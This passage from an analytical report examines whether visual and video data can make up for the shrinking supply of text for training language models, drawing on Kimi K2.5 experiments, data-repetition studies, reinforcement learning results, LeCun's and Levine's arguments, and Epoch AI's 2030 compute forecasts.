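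Moonshot has already moved in this direction. Its newer *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters and built-in vision, and according to Brown and colleagues, its vision encoder was trained from scratch alongside the language model. If others follow, more of the visual data will be in the main training mixture. That could look like a shift from text to images even if the total amount of visual data stayed the same.

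### How early and how much

Before training K2.5, Moonshot compared three schedules with the same total amounts of text and visual data, with visual tokens making up 10% of the total. One schedule included visual data from the beginning, at 10% of tokens. Another introduced it halfway through at 20%, and the third introduced it four-fifths of the way through at 50%.

| Visual data starts | Visual share from then on | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
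|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 10% | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| Halfway | 20% | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| After 80% | 50% | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

Adding images early gave the best visual scores and slightly better scores on most of the text measures. When images were added later, text scores fell at first and then recovered. Moonshot concludes that early training on both kinds of data helps both, which slightly overstates the result. The experiment shows which of the tested schedules harmed text least, but it can't show that images improved text because no model was trained on text alone.

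K2.5 did not follow the best-performing schedule, because Kimi K2 was almost finished before joint training began. If Moonshot used a 10% visual share in joint training, K2.5 trained on about 1.5 trillion visual tokens and 28.5 trillion text tokens in total, so 5% of its training tokens were visual.

An earlier study came to nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. In *Should VLMs Be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025) took versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model saved at several points in its training on 4.3 trillion text tokens. They trained each version on 28 billion tokens of text and captioned images, then on instructions about images. Introducing images four-fifths of the way through the text training worked best, and beat adding them to the finished model by an average of 2% on six visual tasks. The best visual share of the text and image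 mix was between 10% and 20%. Larger shares lowered text scores, and training on images alone sharply lowered both text and visual scores.

The 10% to 20% figure applies only to the final 28 billion tokens of training, which followed 3.4 trillion tokens of text. That is 2.8 billion to 5.6 billion tokens, or less than 0.2% of the total. The best share also depended on the model's size. A model with 79 million parameters did better with more images, so there is little reason to expect the same percentage to suit a model as large as K2.5.

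The disagreement over timing probably comes from how the experiments were set up. Keh and colleagues gave every version the same 28 billion final tokens, so the versions that started on images later had also trained on far more text beforehand. The version that had images from the beginning trained on only 28 billion tokens in total. The finished model had a different handicap: its learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) had fallen almost to zero, and the team had to raise it again.

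Brown and colleagues kept the number of image-text examples fixed and found that training on text alone for the first 25% to 75% of the run clearly lowered scores on questions about images. This agrees with Moonshot's results. Keeping that number fixed is the fairer test of timing, so adding images early looks better for a developer training from scratch. The findings of Keh and colleagues are more useful to someone who already has a partly trained language model.

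Brown and colleagues settled on 70% text sequences and 30% image-text sequences, which gave the best visual results but slightly worse results on text. They chose this mixture to improve vision, so they were probably not trying to replace text.

### Repeating text

The simplest way to stretch text is to train on it again. Muennighoff and colleagues tested the limits of this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), using about 400 training runs with models of up to 9 billion parameters. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens of unrepeated text.

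They summarized the results in a formula for the effective amount of data:

effective data = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. For text, the fitted value of R* was about 15.4. With that value, four passes over the same text are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times as much.

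Khandelwal and colleagues' results for repeated images fit the same formula with an R* of only 1. The two studies used different kinds of models and measured different losses, but the gap is so large that text probably tolerates repetition better than images do.

Epoch AI's figure of 300 trillion tokens already allows for up to five passes over the same text, so only further passes would add to it. Going from five passes to 16 would multiply the value of a text collection by about 2.3, enough for roughly one more year of growth in training sets, but it would take 3.2 times as much compute.

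Newer work suggests that part of the loss from repeating text comes from the standard training recipe. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim and colleagues at Stanford trained small models on only 200 million tokens of text. They used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small and discourages memorization, and combined the predictions of several models. Extrapolating from their results, they estimated that this approach could match the usual recipe with about a fifth of the data. Nobody knows whether the same savings would hold for trillions of tokens, but developers will face a similar shortage if compute keeps growing and the supply of text doesn't.

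Moonshot limited how many times K2.5 could train on each source, which implies that it repeated some of them. Moonshot didn't report how much the repetition helped.

### Filtering and rewriting text

Filtering lets a model learn more from each token. The DataComp-LM project (2024) trained a small classifier to recognize web pages that resemble clear explanations and answers, and kept only the top-scoring tenth. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of the result scored 64% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, beating the best earlier model with open training data by 6.6 points while using 40% less compute. Keh and colleagues started from a language model produced by the same project, and they report that this model beat Meta's Llama 3.2 1B on several text tests.

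A filter this strict also worsens the shortage by discarding 90% of the text. Nvidia built Nemotron-CC (2024), from which Brown and colleagues took their text, to recover some of it. Nvidia combined several classifiers and had language models rewrite pages, including poor ones that a strict filter would have discarded. The full collection had four times as many distinct human-written tokens as DataComp-LM's, and a model trained on it did equally well on MMLU.

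Developers can also reword text instead of repeating it. In its 2025 report on Kimi K2, Moonshot compared training on the same encyclopedia-style text ten times with training once on each of ten rewordings. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the model scored 23.8% with the repeated text and 28.9% with the rewordings. Both versions contained the same facts, so the varied wording seems to have helped the model learn them. Rewording can't supply facts that the original lacks, and the model that does it can introduce errors.

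Of the three ways to stretch text, rewriting has the clearest documented link to a leading model, since K2.5's text processing largely followed Kimi K2's. Better filtering probably contributed to Qwen3.5's gains before instruction training, but Alibaba changed too many other things at once to tell how much.

### Learning from tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning has the strongest claim to the recent gains in mathematics, science and programming. A developer gives the model a problem, collects several answers, and has a program check each one. Training then makes the better answers more likely. In Moonshot's version, the weight given to each answer is

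weight = r − r̄

where r is the answer's reward and r̄ is the average reward of all the answers to that problem. Suppose the model answers a problem eight times, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If two answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers get a weight of 0.75 and become more likely, while the wrong ones get −0.25 and become less likely. (A further term keeps the model from changing too much at once.) If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the rewards teach the model nothing. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems at the edge of what the model can do.

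In this process, the model writes its own training text, and people only need to supply the problems and a way to check the answers. Epoch AI therefore expects that developers could keep scaling compute even if the supply of human-written data grew much more slowly.

The clearest evidence comes from R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, without first training it on worked solutions. The share of correct answers on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. More text can't explain the gain, because the base model was the same.

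Alibaba Cloud attributes most of Qwen3.5's post-training gains over Qwen3 to reinforcement learning on more and harder tasks. Qwen3.5 scored 54.6% on GPQA before instruction training and reinforcement learning, and 88.4% afterwards. Some of that 34-point increase comes from instruction training and from giving the finished model time to reason before it answers. Even so, the increase is many times larger than any effect visual data has had on text performance in experiments so far.

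However, reinforcement learning does not replace pretraining text. It works only if the model already gets some answers right, and it is hard to apply when no program can judge the result, as with a history essay. It also improves performance on tasks, which is different from lowering the loss on ordinary text.

Visual data may play a small part in this kind of training. Moonshot trained K2.5 on visual problems with checkable answers, such as counting objects, reading charts and solving science questions that depend on a diagram. It then tested the model on text alone.

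| Text test | Before visual practice | After visual practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 56.7 | 58.9 |

These are among the best results for visual training improving a leading model's performance on text. But the gains are small, and 2.1 points on GPQA-Diamond is about four of its 198 questions. Moonshot suggests that the practice made the model more certain on written questions that resemble visual ones, such as those involving counting. But a science problem with a diagram also exercises ordinary reasoning, so the same amount of practice on written problems might have helped as much. *Kimi K2.5* does not report a comparison between the two.

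Text can also replace scarce visual data, as it did at one stage of K2.5's training. To prepare the model for visual practice, Moonshot needed examples of a model using software tools to examine pictures, but good ones were scarce. It instead used text-only examples in which the model handled images by writing code. In preliminary tests, this worked much better than adding the visual examples Moonshot had.

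## Is video the next source of progress, as some researchers predict?

Video will probably help developers build better robots and simulations, and it already has in some systems. There is much less evidence that it will make language models better at reasoning. People who call video the next source of progress often don't separate these claims, and some of their best-known arguments are mainly about robots.

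Many of the forecasts start from the shortage of text. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started Safe Superintelligence, said at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that AI had reached peak data. Computing power was still growing, but there was only one internet, so he expected pretraining in its current form to end. As possible ways forward, he mentioned agents, synthetic data (data that AI systems generate) and letting models compute for longer before they answer, but he did not mention video.

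Two years later, the list has held up well. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning account for some of the largest documented gains in mathematics and science, and developers such as Moonshot use models to reword text for training. Pretraining has not ended, though Sutskever gave no date for when it would. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, trained on about twice as many tokens in total as Kimi K2.

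### What text leaves out

Tong and colleagues cite Sutskever on the shortage of text but draw a different conclusion. They call text "a lossy compression of reality", meaning that a written description always omits something. They compare language models to the prisoners in Plato's allegory of the cave, who see only the shadows of objects on a wall. They argue that high-quality text is running out while the visual world offers endless data, so developers should treat visual data as being as important as language.

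Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) made a similar case two years earlier in *Position*. They pointed out that the internet has plenty of text and video, but that people had mostly used video generation for entertainment, even though video captures things about the physical world that are hard to put into words. Neither group gives a date for its prediction.

These researchers are right that developers have barely used the available video. Emu3.5, the model with the most clearly documented video training, used about 0.3% of the footage on YouTube. But text can still be better to learn from, even though it is less complete, if it leaves out details the learner doesn't need. For example, a recipe doesn't specify how hard to press on the knife, which matters to a robot that has to cut but not to someone who wants to know why bread rises.

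In Tong and colleagues' own experiments, video improved their model's navigation plans but hardly changed its ability to predict text. This supports the idea that video contains information text lacks, but not that video can replace text when text runs out.

### The bytes a child sees

The most widely repeated argument for video comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He and three other senior researchers supervised Tong and colleagues' paper, so the two arguments are not independent. LeCun left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and now chairs AMI Labs, which develops world models.

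雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese transcript of LeCun's keynote at a computer-vision conference in September 2026, contains the full calculation. LeCun estimates that the public text on the internet comes to about 20 trillion words, or 30 trillion tokens of two to three bytes each:

30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

One person would need about 400,000 years to read it all. For the child, LeCun starts with the optic nerves, which carry signals from the eyes to the brain. Each has about a million fibers, and each fiber carries about one byte per second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so the total is:

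2 million fibers × 1 byte per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

(The transcript gives 60,000 waking hours, which must be a mistake, because four years contain only about 35,000 hours. The 16,000 figure comes from an earlier version and matches the stated total.) LeCun concludes that a small child has taken in as much data as all the public text on the internet, and that AI cannot reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone.

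Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records an earlier version of LeCun's claim, in which a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the largest language models. That calculation assumed 10 bytes per second for each nerve fiber and a training set of 10 trillion tokens. The newer one assumes a tenth of that rate for each fiber and about five times as many bytes of text, which together remove the child's lead.

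Counting the child's data the way developers count video changes the result even more. Each row below compares the same 16,000 hours with the same 30 trillion text tokens.

| Way of counting what the child sees | Total | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Optic nerves, 10 bytes per fiber per second | 1,150 terabytes | 13 times as much |
| Optic nerves, 1 byte per fiber per second | 115 terabytes | 1.3 times as much |
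| Ordinary compressed video, 0.2 megabytes per second | 11.5 terabytes | about an eighth |
| 256 visual tokens per second | 15 billion tokens | about 1/2,000 |
| Epoch AI's text equivalent, 22 tokens per second | 1.3 billion tokens | about 1/24,000 |

None of these rates is the correct one. Depending on which is used, the comparison ranges from 13 times as much to 1/24,000 as much, so we can infer very little from it about how much a model could learn.

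### Compression and redundancy

Raw bytes are a poor measure of information because much of the data may be redundant. Epoch AI's rate of 22 text tokens per second is about 44 bytes per second, about 45,000 times less than the 2 megabytes per second in LeCun's calculation.

Text also compresses, though by much less. A program can use a language model to compress text by storing tokens in fewer bits when the model gives them higher probability. At a perplexity of 15, roughly what Tong and colleagues' models achieved, the average token takes log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits. That is about half a byte instead of three, so the text shrinks about sixfold.

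LeCun accepts that video is redundant but considers this an advantage. According to Le, LeCun argues that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. In self-supervised learning, a model learns without labels by predicting one part of the data from another, as a language model does when it predicts the next token. If the parts were unrelated, the model would have nothing to learn. A perfectly compressed file, for example, has no redundancy, so it looks like random digits and no model could predict how it continues.

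This is a good answer to the objection that video compresses well. But some redundancy only trains a model to copy the previous frame, while predicting that a cup will fall when someone pushes it off a table requires some knowledge of how objects behave. Both kinds of redundancy make a video file smaller, so its size doesn't show how much of each the footage contains. The best way to find out is to train models on the footage. When Hwang and colleagues trained on raw video, nearly all of the improvement came from the first 47,000 hours.

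### How much video the argument calls for

Even if the byte comparison were sound, it would be a poor reason to collect more video. TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough*, a summary of a podcast interview, equates 10¹⁴ bytes with 15,000 hours of video, or half an hour of uploads to YouTube. If that is enough for a child to learn how the world works, the other 2.4 billion hours are unnecessary.

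Developers passed this amount long ago, with over a million hours of video for V-JEPA 2 and 20 million for an early version of Cosmos. Models take in less data from each hour than an eye does. At one frame per second and 224 by 224 pixels, video holds about 0.15 megabytes of raw pixel values per second, a thirteenth of LeCun's figure for a child. Even at that rate, a million hours would hold nearly five times as many bytes as the child has seen. Yet V-JEPA 2 needed pictures of the intermediate steps to pick up a cup and put it down somewhere else.

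In the same keynote, LeCun also says that a 17-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Car companies have billions of hours of driving data, including what the human drivers did, and still have no car that can drive itself anywhere under all conditions. If so, they lack a better way to learn from the data. LeCun would agree, since his main complaint is about training methods. The byte comparison is therefore a better argument for research into new methods than for treating video as a large new supply of training data.

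Children also do more than watch. They grasp things, drop them and ask questions, which a model trained on recorded video can't do. LeCun replies that babies under three months already learn a good deal about the world, even though they can hardly affect it. That shows observation is enough for some basic knowledge, but a four-year-old has also had several years of practice at acting on the world.

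Another problem is that people blind from birth learn to speak and reason without any of the visual data in LeCun's calculation. He mentions touch alongside vision, but he counts only data from the eyes. Vision may be a very efficient way to learn about space and movement, but it can't be necessary for reasoning in general.

The comparison also ignores how much work can go into a short text. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes how hard it was to predict the paths of the planets, some of which appear to move backward in the sky. The problem became much simpler once astronomers understood that the Earth is a planet moving around the Sun. He uses the story to show that a good representation makes prediction easier. But that discovery fits into one sentence of under 100 bytes, and a model can learn it by reading. A model that had only video of the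 night sky would have to repeat centuries of astronomy to reach it.

### Why text has worked better so far

LeCun now describes learning from video as much harder than learning from text. He told Manyika that he had worked on video prediction for at least ten years, hoping that a model would learn how the world works. He was surprised when a simple form of prediction worked so well for text.

LeCun's explanation is that a language model can assign a probability to every possible next word, because the vocabulary is finite, whereas nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. When a camera pans across a room, nothing in the earlier frames reveals what will come into view. He argues that a model trained to predict pixels therefore produces a blurry average of the possibilities, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, a report on a talk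 he gave in Paris.

This claim is too strong as a description of current models. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token sequences, and language models handle this by predicting one token at a time. Emu3 does the same with images. Models that generate images from noise also produce sharp pictures, because they generate one plausible outcome instead of an average of them all. The more lasting problem is that a model can waste capacity on unpredictable detail.

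LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, the feature-prediction method behind V-JEPA 2. In his keynote, he advised researchers to stop working on generative models and language models.

Sergey Levine offered a different explanation in his newsletter, *Learning and Control*, in June 2025. Levine is a robotics researcher at UC Berkeley and co-founded Physical Intelligence, which develops models for controlling robots. His essay, "Language Models in Plato's Cave", uses the same allegory as Tong and colleagues but tries to explain why language models succeeded where video models failed.

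latentnumber (2025), in *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, an online discussion of the essay, quotes the central argument. Language models learn with a simple algorithm and end up with abilities that resemble those of the human mind. One might conclude that the mind learns in a similar way. If that were true, the same kind of prediction should also work on video, since people learn a great deal by watching the world. Levine thinks it more likely that language models copy the results of human thinking from what people have written. They can then skip the difficult step of learning about the world from experience, and video models can't.

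In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, a podcast interview from later that year, Dwarkesh Patel asked Levine to expand on this. Levine described a camera pointed out of a window at clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A model could use all its capacity on the physics of clouds and never learn how the people behave. Text doesn't have this problem, because the people who wrote it already picked out what mattered to them.

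LeCun and Levine largely agree about what is wrong with predicting video. Both think a model needs an abstract representation that leaves out most of the detail. LeCun expects a neural network to learn one by itself, while Levine points out that in text, people have already left out the detail. They disagree about whether a better training method would be enough for a model to learn to reason from video.

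The most direct evidence so far favors Levine's view, at least on language. Hwang and colleagues tested raw-video training close to what LeCun recommends, using about ten times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake. It brought no clear gain on text. However, Kimi K3 is more than a thousand times larger than either their language model or V-JEPA 2's encoder. A feature-predicting video model as large as Kimi K3 might do things that the small ones can't.

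AMI Labs might be the company to try this, but outsiders would have trouble following its progress. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a September 2026 TechCrunch report, names AMI Labs as a leading example of a developer that discloses little about its world models.

Patel also raised an explanation he had heard from a Google DeepMind researcher, that video doesn't improve a model's answers to written questions because text already has a high-level meaning inside the model, while images are just compressed pixels. This can't be the full explanation, because Tong and colleagues used an encoder that represents what a picture shows, and its effect on text was about as small as that of raw pixels.

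Levine's account also has weak points. Video models may have lagged only because developers trained them on the wrong objective or with less computing power. Veo 3 can solve some mazes, which shows that video models can do more than produce footage to watch. And even if pretraining mostly copies human thought, reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it has copied.

LeCun's prediction that text alone will not lead to human-level intelligence has no date, so it is hard to test. It also matters less now because many leading models already train on images. His advice to abandon language models has not held up well so far, because these models have continued to improve quickly in mathematics, science and programming, and no developer has published evidence that video caused the improvement.

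### Robots and simulated worlds

Levine is more optimistic about video for robots. A robot is always trying to complete a task, so it has a way to decide which parts of a scene matter. He told Patel to imagine watching recordings of all kinds of sports for a year and only then learning that he would have to play tennis. Someone who knew about the tennis from the start would learn far more from them. For the same reason, Levine expects robots that learn by acting to make better use of video. He says adding web data already helps them cope with new situations.

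His median estimate for a robot that can run a household by itself was five years, or about 2030. He hoped robots would be doing some useful job for real customers within one or two years, by late 2026 or 2027. He didn't attribute this progress to video alone. Physical Intelligence builds its robot models on Gemma, a Google model already trained on text and images, and then trains them on recordings of robots at work.

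Fei-Fei Li, a computer-vision researcher who co-founded the company World Labs, makes the case for world models in World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). The essay, published on 3 June, separates three kinds of system that people call world models:

- A renderer produces images for people to look at, as a video generator does. The buildings in a generated drone shot may look perfect from above but fall apart if the viewer tries to go down to street level.
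- A simulator produces the state of a scene, including the shape, position and movement of each object, so that a program can calculate what happens next.
- A planner takes an observation and a goal and produces an action, such as a movement of a robot's arm.

Li thinks the simulator matters most, because a system that represents the state of a scene can both draw it and work out the effects of an action. She expects the three to merge into one model eventually, but doesn't say when.

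In the essay, Li writes that internet video is plentiful for renderers, but that simulators and planners face acute data shortages. Simulators need three-dimensional scenes labeled with shapes and materials, which are orders of magnitude scarcer than video. Planners need recordings of robots, and Levine estimated that Physical Intelligence had 10 to 100 times less data than developers use for multimodal training. Abundant video therefore helps renderers most, and Li considers them the least suitable kind of world model for designing a building or training a robot.

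Li credits language models with an extraordinary command of concepts and reasoning, and wants world models to add an understanding of physical space. She doesn't predict that world models will improve reasoning in language.

World Labs' *Research & Insights* has since listed a July project that used simulated copies of real places to train and test robots, and the release of a new world model, Atlas, on 1 September. SiliconANGLE's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs debuts Atlas* (2026) reports that Atlas can turn a single image into a detailed three-dimensional environment that users can view from any angle. Outside developers got access in November.

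The chipmaker AMD agreed in September to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion, according to *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026). World Labs (2026) expects the deal to close by the end of the year. The price shows that AMD takes world models seriously, but no single model can yet draw, simulate and plan equally well.

Planning robots were still at an early stage in June, when Li wrote that nearly all the impressive demonstrations had taken place in tightly controlled laboratories. General-purpose language models have recently succeeded in robot tests, which casts some doubt on LeCun's claim that such models are a dead end for the physical world, but nobody has measured how much of that success comes from visual training.

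AMI Labs also has practical aims. LeCun said in Paris that world models would first be useful for controlling factories, engines and other complex systems, and that AMI's video models can already detect when something impossible happens on screen. Both are plausible uses of video, even if it doesn't make a model better at answering written questions.

### What more data would achieve by 2030

In its 2024 report, Epoch AI took a middle position, expecting images, video and audio to contribute moderately to scaling. It forecast that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, and that developers would run into limits on electricity and chips before they ran out of data.

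The forecast for computing power still looks reasonable. A run of that size would be about 400 times larger than the record run for Grok 4 in July 2025. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as Epoch AI assumed, developers would reach that size around the end of 2029.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute for a training run is about 0.3 × (number of tokens)², so the 2030 run would need roughly 820 trillion tokens, 2.7 times the estimated stock of usable text. If visual data and audio tripled the supply, which the report described as plausible, there would be just enough.

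But this assumes that a text-equivalent token of video improves the model as much as a token of text. If visual data barely improves a model's language ability, as experiments on smaller models suggest, the model would be only about as good at text as one of the same size trained on 300 trillion text tokens. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, the part of its text loss that depends on the amount of data would be about a third higher than with 820 trillion tokens of text. The extra video could still make the model much better at working with images or controlling a robot.

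Epoch AI's 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, leaves open the possibility that video will be the next source of progress, because the gains Epoch AI expects from new data need not be in language. Epoch AI also suggested in 2024 that AI-generated data could substantially enlarge the supply of training data, an idea closer to what Sutskever had in mind.
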